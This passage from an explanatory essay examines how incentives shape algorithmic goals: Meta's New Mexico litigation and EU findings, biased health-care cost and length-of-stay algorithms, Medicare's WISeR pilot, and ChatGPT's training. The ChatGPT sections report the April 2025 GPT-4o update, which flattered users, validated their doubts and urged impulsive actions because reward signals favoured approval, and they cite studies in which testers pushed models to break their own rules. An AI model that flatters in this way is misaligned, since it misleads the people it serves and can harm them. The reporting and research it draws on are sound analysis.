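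The New Mexico judge took nearly the opposite view on both points, ordering Meta to hide like counts and treating limits on the feed as probably unlawful. The California ruling does not bind New Mexico's courts, but it suggests that the order on like counts is more open to challenge than the judge supposed, and that the Constitution could be read to allow limits on the feed.

### Supervision, criticism and appeal

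New Mexico also asked for a child safety monitor, an outsider to check on Meta. The judge refused, again comparing Meta to a factory. A factory monitor would usually measure known pollutants against set limits, but the one the state wanted would have chosen the pollutants, set the limits and decided whether the factory should make a different product.

Meta will instead report on its own progress twice a year, in public court filings. The state can go back to court if Meta misses a requirement, and the judge may appoint a monitor later if one requirement keeps causing disputes. Anyone with a test account can check whether notifications stop at 10 pm, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell how many children the age-prediction software has missed. However, Meta must keep its research data programmes open, and university oversight boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies to use them.

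Some critics think the judge went too far. On Techdirt, a technology news site, Mike Masnick argues that judges are not product designers and do not understand the trade-offs involved. He considers the required warnings compelled speech and the ban on certain features suppression of speech, and he asks readers who trust this judge whether they would trust every other judge with the same power. He concedes that Meta itself suggested many of the changes, which makes his objection more serious as a warning about future cases than as a complaint about this one.

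Masnick also disputes the evidence of harm. The judge relied heavily on Zachary Ward, a health science expert, who estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Ward used a state survey and adjusted for the other factors it recorded. This adjustment cannot fully rule out Masnick's alternative explanation, that troubled teenagers turn to social media because they lack other help. Another state witness, Jean Twenge, cited experiments in which people who cut down on social media became less lonely and depressed. These experiments are better evidence of cause, though they do not confirm Ward's figure. Meta's experts testified that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm.

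The five-year period pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond, so Meta cannot use up the five years by litigating. An appeal could still delay the end of the case for a long time.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The New Mexico judge wrote that rules on infinite scroll and autoplay should come from a legislature or an executive agency. The European Union has both a statute, the Digital Services Act, and an agency to enforce it. The act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each of these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, including risks to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must consider the platform's recommender system.

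The platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks, and the Act lists changes to the recommender system among the possible measures. The Commission therefore doesn't have to compare a feed to a factory. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and impose daily penalties while the breach continues.

The Act's duty to reduce risks effectively is no more exact than the requests the New Mexico judge rejected as vague, but the Commission can apply it because it has continuing powers. It can demand documents, reject a weak plan and ask for a better one. Independent auditors also examine each large platform every year. A judge, by contrast, has to put most of the detail into an order at the start. The Act also binds all the large platforms, but the Commission investigates them one at a time, so TikTok faced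 the Commission's demands five months before Meta did.

The first findings came in February 2026. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission found that TikTok "rewards" users with new videos as they scroll and could push them into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok change its app's design. The maximum fine would be 6% of the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

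In July the Commission made similar findings against Meta over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It believes Meta did not properly assess how this design affects users' health, and that its existing safeguards do not work well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the possible fine at up to $12 billion if Meta does not disable autoplay and infinite scroll.

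The November findings on TikTok deal more directly with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if it is about sadness, isolation or body image. The New Mexico judge had described the same effect on Meta's platforms and ordered information screens. The Commission instead wants TikTok to change the feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

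| | New Mexico's order | The Commission's preliminary position |
|---|---|---|
| Who would benefit | Mainly users under 18 in one state | Users across the EU, including adults |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No change | Meta should disable them |
| Ranking | Meta keeps its objective, but may not recommend minors to unconnected adults | Less orientation towards engagement |
| Legal status | Court judgment, open to appeal | Findings that the companies can still contest |

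The demand for a recommender less oriented towards engagement comes closer to changing a feed's goal than anything in the New Mexico order, but none of the three sets of findings had led to a final decision by early November 2026. At this stage a company can examine the Commission's file, answer the allegations and offer its own commitments. The Commission might accept a modest offer, such as more prominent reminders to take a break, and leave the ranking much as it is.

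TikTok called the February findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means. It can point out that the duties in the Act do not mention addictive design or infinite scroll, so the Commission has to treat them as examples of a broader risk to well-being. The Act's preamble supports the Commission's reading because it refers to interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", but a preamble only helps courts interpret a law and creates no duties by itself. Companies can also argue that disabling infinite scroll for every adult is disproportionate when the strongest evidence of harm concerns teenagers and heavy users.

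The Commission's case is easier to prove in one respect. New Mexico had to show that Meta's platforms were a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis, whereas the Commission can succeed under the Act by showing that a company assessed a serious risk badly or did too little to reduce it.

### Can damages alone change a goal?

If courts in the United States are reluctant to change a feed, they can still make it expensive. A maximum fine of $12 billion, at 6% of turnover, implies that Meta takes in about $200 billion a year, or $550 million a day. The main sums compare with that as follows:

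| Payment | Amount | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury penalty | $375 million | 16 hours of revenue |
| New Mexico fund | $567 million | 1 day |
| Settlement with 48 states | $18 billion over ten years | 3 days in each year |
| Maximum fine under the Digital Services Act | $12 billion | 22 days |
| New Mexico privacy award | $25 billion | 45 days |

The New Mexico penalty came in March 2026, around the time a Los Angeles jury found Meta to blame in a lawsuit over social media addiction. Morningstar's *Meta*, an analyst's note, called the financial penalties in both cases "quite negligible" for a company of Meta's size. Meta's shares still fell 8% in a day, a loss many times larger than the penalties. Morningstar pointed to greater regulatory risk for social media as a whole, so investors may have worried about what other courts and legislatures would do. Meta has appealed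 against the Los Angeles verdict, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The largest award comes from a separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation. It arose because Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. Jurors found more than 43 million violations. At $5,000 each, these would have cost Meta $219 billion, but the judge reduced the total to $25 billion (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The sum grows by 15% a year, or $3.75 billion in the first year, so a long appeal would be expensive if Meta lost.

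Lawyers for New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change its conduct only if the award affected its share price. The shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The rise is weak evidence that investors were unconcerned, because Meta was due to report earnings that afternoon, and investors may have feared a larger award or expected a successful appeal.

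The size of a payment matters less than whether it depends on what the company does next. Suppose a safer feed for teenagers would cost Meta $1 billion a year in revenue. A fine for past conduct gives Meta no reason by itself to change the feed, because Meta owes the fine either way. But if keeping the old feed brings a one-in-five chance each year of another $10 billion award, the expected cost is $2 billion a year, and the safer feed becomes cheaper. Damages can therefore change a feed's goal if they lead people at the company to expect further awards.

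New Mexico's award could have had that effect. The state has about 2.1 million residents, so $942 million is roughly $450 per resident. At the same rate, awards across the United States would total about $150 billion, or three quarters of Meta's annual revenue. This calculation is crude, since other juries might find fewer violations or none, but it shows why a small state's victory could alarm a large company.

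The August 2026 settlement with 48 other states removed much of that threat. It amounts to less than $60 per resident. Newsquawk's *Meta (META) to pay USD 18bln over 10 years* describes the money as funding for youth online safety, and ABC News reports that the deal also released Meta from future liability over Cambridge Analytica. Meta expected a legal expense of about $10 billion in the third quarter but left the rest of its financial guidance unchanged, so it evidently did not expect any product changes to reduce its revenue much in the near term. It could already absorb smaller sums, since in the second quarter it recorded $2.4 billion in legal charges and still expected higher operating income than in 2025 (Meta, 2026).

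Unlike damages, a settlement can include promises about the product, such as the features for teenagers that Meta agreed to when it faced the states' attorneys general. The Digital Services Act can also target future conduct, with daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until it complies. For Meta, that would be about $27 million a day, or $10 billion a year.

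## Health care algorithms that predict cost and length of stay

Penalties can lead a company to change a system's goal, but other financial incentives can counteract them. In American health care, payments often reward whoever spends less on patients. This incentive can shape a system's goal when designers choose what the software will predict, or later, when managers judge staff by the software's forecasts or pay contractors for refusing requests.

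### Ranking patients by their future cost

Many US hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex health needs. Places are limited, so they use software to decide who needs the help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients who scored higher than 97% of the others automatically qualified to be considered for the extra help.

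The researchers compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The software, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and cost was a poor proxy for illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 paper that revisits the case, attributes the gap to unequal access to care, which makes white patients more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities.

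Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

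The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* raises the limitation that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre, and the national data partly address it.

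This result could have occurred without anyone intending it. The software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked its forecasts against later bills would have found nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed even a conventional test of whether cost was a valid measure.

Convenience only partly explains the choice of cost as the target. Insurers record cost for every patient in the same unit, but their records also contain diagnoses. The organisations that buy such software also hope to save money, and a list of expensive patients helps them find where they could. The manufacturer seems more likely to have followed an industry habit that suited buyers' budgets than to have been protecting a profitable secret, because it was willing to test another target.

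The Washington Post identified the algorithm's manufacturer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, and New York's regulators soon told UnitedHealth to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule requiring health care providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. Yet that year *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* still described these algorithms as often designed to predict future spending. Comparing possible targets to find the less biased one need not be difficult, since the method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* needs only about 1,000 patients' records.

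### nH Predict and its staff targets

Managers can also turn a sound software forecast into a goal. The best-known example comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a fixed amount per member, so an insurer keeps more when it spends less on care.

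Rehabilitation in a nursing home after a hospital stay is a large expense. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages this care for insurers. Its tool nH Predict compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones to forecast how long the patient will need to stay. Families can use such a forecast to prepare for a parent's return, for example by arranging help and fitting a handrail.

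In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth managers had also made the forecast a target for staff. Employees had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, or risk discipline.

For a forecast of 20 days, a 1% margin is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average across many patients, staff would have more room, but they would still have to offset each unusually long stay with short ones. The target also made the forecasts harder to check. If the software predicts 20 days for a patient who needs 30, the record would normally show the error, but if staff end coverage at 20 days and the patient goes home, the record shows an accurate prediction.

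UnitedHealth denies that the software decides coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an Optum spokesperson called the tool "a guide" to the help patients may need and said that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. Both this and STAT's account can be true, because an employee can make every decision and still follow the forecast to keep their job.

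Other evidence is consistent with pressure to refuse care but does not establish what caused the refusals. In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Many insurers relaxed their checks early in the pandemic, which probably explains part of the rise.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

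Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, in a case named after the estate of Gene Lokken. A similar suit followed against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict. The Minnesota complaint alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these refusals, but that only about 0.2% of members appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the first figure does not mean that 90% of all refusals were wrong. If the second figure is accurate, an insurer could make many wrong refusals and rarely have to reverse one.

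In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs again argue that members paid premiums for a promised review of their insurance claims, and that UnitedHealth replaced that review with nH Predict. UnitedHealth has reserved the right to argue that Medicare law overrides all the claims and that the plaintiffs did not complete the required appeals (*Joint Status Report*, 2025).

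Law360 reports that in March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement. These records may be the most useful evidence, because they could show whether the staff targets were a local management practice or part of the plan for the product.

The case is still some way from a trial. The plaintiffs want to represent other affected members as a class, and in May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadline for their expert evidence on that question to September. UnitedHealth filed a revised answer to the complaint on September 4. Because the plaintiffs' theory rests on contract, UnitedHealth would owe them only money for breaking a promise if they win, and it could avoid the next such claim by changing either its practice or the promise.

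### Rules that require a human decision

Since January 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has required Medicare Advantage insurers to generally follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's medical history and doctors' recommendations. A physician or other qualified professional must review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. In February 2024, CMS explained that insurers may use an algorithm to assist a decision, but cannot end nursing home coverage solely because software predicted that the stay would be over, and must reassess the patient first.

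States have passed similar laws. California's law, in force since January 2025, leaves decisions about medical necessity to licensed professionals and bars insurers from relying only on data about groups of patients. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* lists Washington, Texas and Arizona among the states where AI alone may not refuse a request. These laws mostly protect people with private insurance, because federal law prevents states from regulating most of what Medicare Advantage plans do.

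All these rules constrain how an insurer refuses coverage, but they don't change what it gains by refusing. They should stop the crudest practice, in which software ends coverage and nobody looks at the patient. They are weaker against the practice that STAT described, because naviHealth already had people making decisions. A clinician who has to stay within 1% of a forecast can reassess the patient, sign the form and still follow the forecast. A rule against tying staff evaluations to the forecast would address that pressure more directly, and an inspector could check compliance by reading the company's performance targets.

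CMS proposed additional rules on AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but did not adopt them the following spring. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) calls for more transparency about how AI tools approve or refuse claims. That transparency would help outsiders find a biased threshold in the software, but they would also need to know how managers treat the people who use the software.

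### How Medicare pays its own reviewers

While CMS was limiting how private insurers could use algorithms, it was planning to use them in traditional Medicare. Its pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies, most of them technology firms, review doctors' requests before treatment, and CMS encourages the companies to use AI. If a doctor treats a patient without asking first, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

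CMS had a reason to add checks. Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more by providing more treatment, and in 2023 less than 1% of spending on outpatient and doctors' services needed advance approval, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. CMS has cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasted. CMS's notice of the pilot, *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), reported that some Medicare Advantage plans using such technology could approve clear cases almost instantly.

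The companies earn money only when Medicare does not pay for a treatment. The formula in CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* for a refused request amounts to:

payment = average cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount removes savings that Medicare's earlier checks would have produced. For a treatment that costs Medicare $1,000, with a 10% discount and a full quality score, a refusal earns the company $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 1 = $225, and an approval earns nothing. The lowest quality score cuts the payment by only 10%, to $202.50, which a company could offset by issuing about 11% more refusals that qualify for payment.

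CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that other safeguards discourage wrong refusals. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company pays for each new review but can receive only one payment per patient for a given service. The company earns nothing if a resubmission succeeds within 120 days, and it must return the money if the patient or doctor later wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot.

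Several of these safeguards depend on somebody challenging the refusal. Suppose a second review costs the company $50 and always overturns a wrong refusal. If 60% of doctors resubmit, the company loses $50 in those cases and keeps $225 in the rest, for an average gain of $60 per wrong refusal. Resubmissions alone would make wrong refusals unprofitable only if more than 82% of doctors challenged them. Much of the deterrence therefore has to come from the audits and the threat of removal.

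A company could make refusals of care more likely without programming software to refuse it. It could build a model that estimates without bias whether a request meets Medicare's criteria, then set a higher threshold for automatic approval, which would send more requests to a clinician who might refuse them. A company that profits only from refusals has a reason to prefer the higher threshold, and can describe it as caution.

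A public body created this incentive, although it has no shareholders and the law that lets it run such pilots requires it to preserve or improve the quality of care. It could have copied the way Medicare pays its regular regional contractors, which is for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Even UnitedHealth's incentive in Medicare Advantage comes partly from the government, which chose to pay insurers a fixed sum per member.

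### WISeR's first results

The pilot quickly reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, covering the two years before the launch and the first six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* gives the estimated effects, and Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes:

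| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere | Estimated effect of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% | −15% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% | About −20% |
| Services planned for the pilot but left out | −2% | +5% | No significant change |

The services that CMS left out are a useful comparison because a general decline in treatment in the six states should have affected them too. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services fell only from 21% to 18%. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett suggested that doctors may be adapting, in which case the pilot could add paperwork with "relatively little change in who gets care".

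The study cannot show whether patients missed treatment they needed. Delays may also explain some of the early drop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained records that describe a chaotic start. Hanson reports that 459 decision letters were overdue in New Jersey in February, some by almost three weeks, although the company was supposed to answer within three days. In Arizona, the contractor had sent no decision letters by late February. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received in about two weeks.

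*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), published by EFF, says the documents also contain reports of harm to patients. These are largely complaints from providers, which can show that something went wrong but not how often. The companies mostly blamed technical problems and a rushed launch, and the Arizona contractor said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

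The refusal rates are more closely related to the payment formula. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" in March and later demanded a plan to correct them. By contrast, PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health in Texas approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review.

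Both companies work under the same formula, so the formula alone cannot explain such different results. The mix of requests may differ between the states, and the companies may differ in their software, staff or caution about upsetting CMS. The Texas figures also suggest that human review can matter, since more than half of the requests that did not pass at first were later approved.

The pilot tested advance approval, AI and payment by savings together, so its results don't show how much of the fall in treatment was due to the payment formula. CMS could find out by paying some of the companies a flat fee per review, checking how many of each group's refusals were correct, and then comparing the two groups.

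Congress may end the WISeR pilot first. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to bar federal money for it, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot. The temporary spending law that left it running expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off its funding.

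## ChatGPT: user ratings, written rules and advertising

Health care software usually predicts one quantity, such as cost or length of stay, so its goal is easy to name. No single measurement captures how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers train chatbots on large numbers of ratings. Who rates the answers and how much each rating counts affect a chatbot's goal as much as the ranking weights affect a feed's. The best-documented case is ChatGPT, which more than 1.2 billion people used each week by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

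### How ratings become a goal

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text by training on a huge body of writing. The developer then trains it on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software rates them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that rated highly.

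People cannot rate answers fast enough for this, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate them. Human raters see two answers and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers fit the scores so that:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A 73% of the time. Training then uses the score as a proxy for the raters' preferences. AI models can also compare answers, as in a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which a model follows a written list of principles.

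Developers combine several such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules and popular with users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model ends up behaving. OpenAI does not give the weights, but invented numbers can show how they work. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan:

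| | Main signal | User ratings | Total if user ratings have weight 0.25 | Total if user ratings have weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1.3 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.825 | 1.5 |

Once the weight on user ratings passes 0.5, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still prefers candour.

Changes to a feed's weights take effect the next time someone opens the app, but a chatbot's reward weights act only during training, so correcting a bad one means retraining the model or going back to an older version. The developer can make a quicker but shallower fix by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

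### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy, the technical term for this behaviour, as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

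The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including some to the model's memory, had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

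Other research supports the idea that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Training on ratings and selecting for repeat visits could therefore both make a chatbot more flattering.

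OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a related reason. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up ratings and usage. Mistakes caused by a proxy used in training will tend to pass a test that relies on the same proxy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

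By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day. However, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the restored version, from March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

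In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up data. No regulator ordered any of this, and the withdrawal took days, far less time than any legal remedy for Facebook's or Instagram's feeds. But the flattery had become a public embarrassment, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act.

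### The part played by growth targets

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot in early 2023, and that some colleagues found this controversial. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

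OpenAI had built many candidates for the April update and tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users of one candidate, known internally as HH, preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it prolonged conversations and validated users too readily.

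The reporting shows that HH did better on the measures OpenAI watched, and that staff's written and spoken objections did not outweigh those results. It does not show that anyone asked for a flattering chatbot in order to increase use. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, replied that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and watches whether people return because this shows the product is useful enough to come back to.

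That is often true, but people may also return to a chatbot because they have become dependent on it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have caused some of the harm, or lonely and troubled people may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, return visits measure well-being no better for ChatGPT than for Instagram, so OpenAI needs another way to measure the long-term satisfaction it promised to value.

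In August 2025, OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default model to GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had previously said it wanted people to use ChatGPT only when it was helpful (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*).

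OpenAI did not always put growth first. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite protests from people who had grown attached to it. This sacrificed little growth, because only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o each day.

### Written rules that enter training

Most corporate principles are not part of the software, so employees have to remember to apply them. Some AI companies also use theirs to train and test their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI described it as the starting point for shaping a model's behaviour, and in training it rewards models partly for giving answers that follow the spec.

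Anthropic has a similar document for its chatbot Claude, called a constitution. The January 2026 version gives reasons for most of its guidance and includes instructions not to flatter users or encourage them to rely on Claude against their interests. Anthropic has Claude use the document to write training examples and rank possible answers, and those rankings can directly shape what later versions of Claude learn.

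A voluntary code like the Model Spec can change the objective itself, because its rules can affect the score each answer receives during training. By contrast, Meta could say that its feed was for meaningful interaction while the feed's formula counted insults and friendly comments alike. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the April update, but other signals outweighed that guidance, and no launch test checked whether the model followed it.

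The companies also write these rules, decide how much weight to give them and can change them. Microsoft, for example, published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 but was not yet using it in training, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*.

### How closely models follow their rules

Outsiders can test a published rule by writing prompts that should trigger it and grading the answers. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues did this in *SpecEval* (2025) for 16 models from six developers, using more than 100 statements from the developers' documents. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. AI models graded the answers, and in some cases a developer's model graded another of its models' answers as breaking the rules.

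Some failures come from the rules themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested 12 models on scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate principles, such as fairness to customers and a business's need for revenue. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the Model Spec in scenarios where they disagreed sharply with one another. The researchers traced some of these problems to contradictions and ambiguities in the spec. Several of the researchers worked with Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, although they also tested Anthropic's models.

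Newer models seem to follow their developers' written rules more closely. Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, broke Anthropic's constitution into about 200 testable rules and had an AI agent try to make Claude models violate them. *How well do models follow their constitutions?* (2026) reports violations in about 15% of tests for Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and about 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (early 2026). The older model had not been through the same training on the constitution, so the improvement is some evidence that such training works. However, other parts of the training had also changed, and the violation rate depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to cause violations.

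### What OpenAI promised about advertising

Advertising gives a chatbot's owner a new source of income that could conflict with the chatbot's written rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI put its advertising plans aside in December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced an upcoming test of advertisements in the United States. It said that advertisements would not influence answers, would always be separate and labelled, and would not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. OpenAI also stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and said that it put users' trust ahead of revenue.

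The test began on February 9 for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system matched advertisements to the topic of a conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to advertisements. Users of the free plan could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day.

The advertising business was reportedly earning at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks. By the end of August, the rate had reached $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, OpenAI was offering advertisements in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. That month it announced a test of larger visual advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

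OpenAI's advertising rules have been less stable than its principles. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company changed the rules four times between March and August, when it began allowing some health and finance advertisements. Allowing these advertisements does not by itself break the January promise, which concerned the conversations where advertisements appear, not the products they sell. In May, the NAI, an advertising industry body, found that OpenAI's policy still excluded advertisements from conversations about mental and personal health and from those in which a user was emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

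Rival companies have made other choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, while Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements elsewhere on its platforms. Anthropic gives up less revenue by forgoing advertisements than OpenAI would, because it earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users.

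### Does advertising reward time spent?

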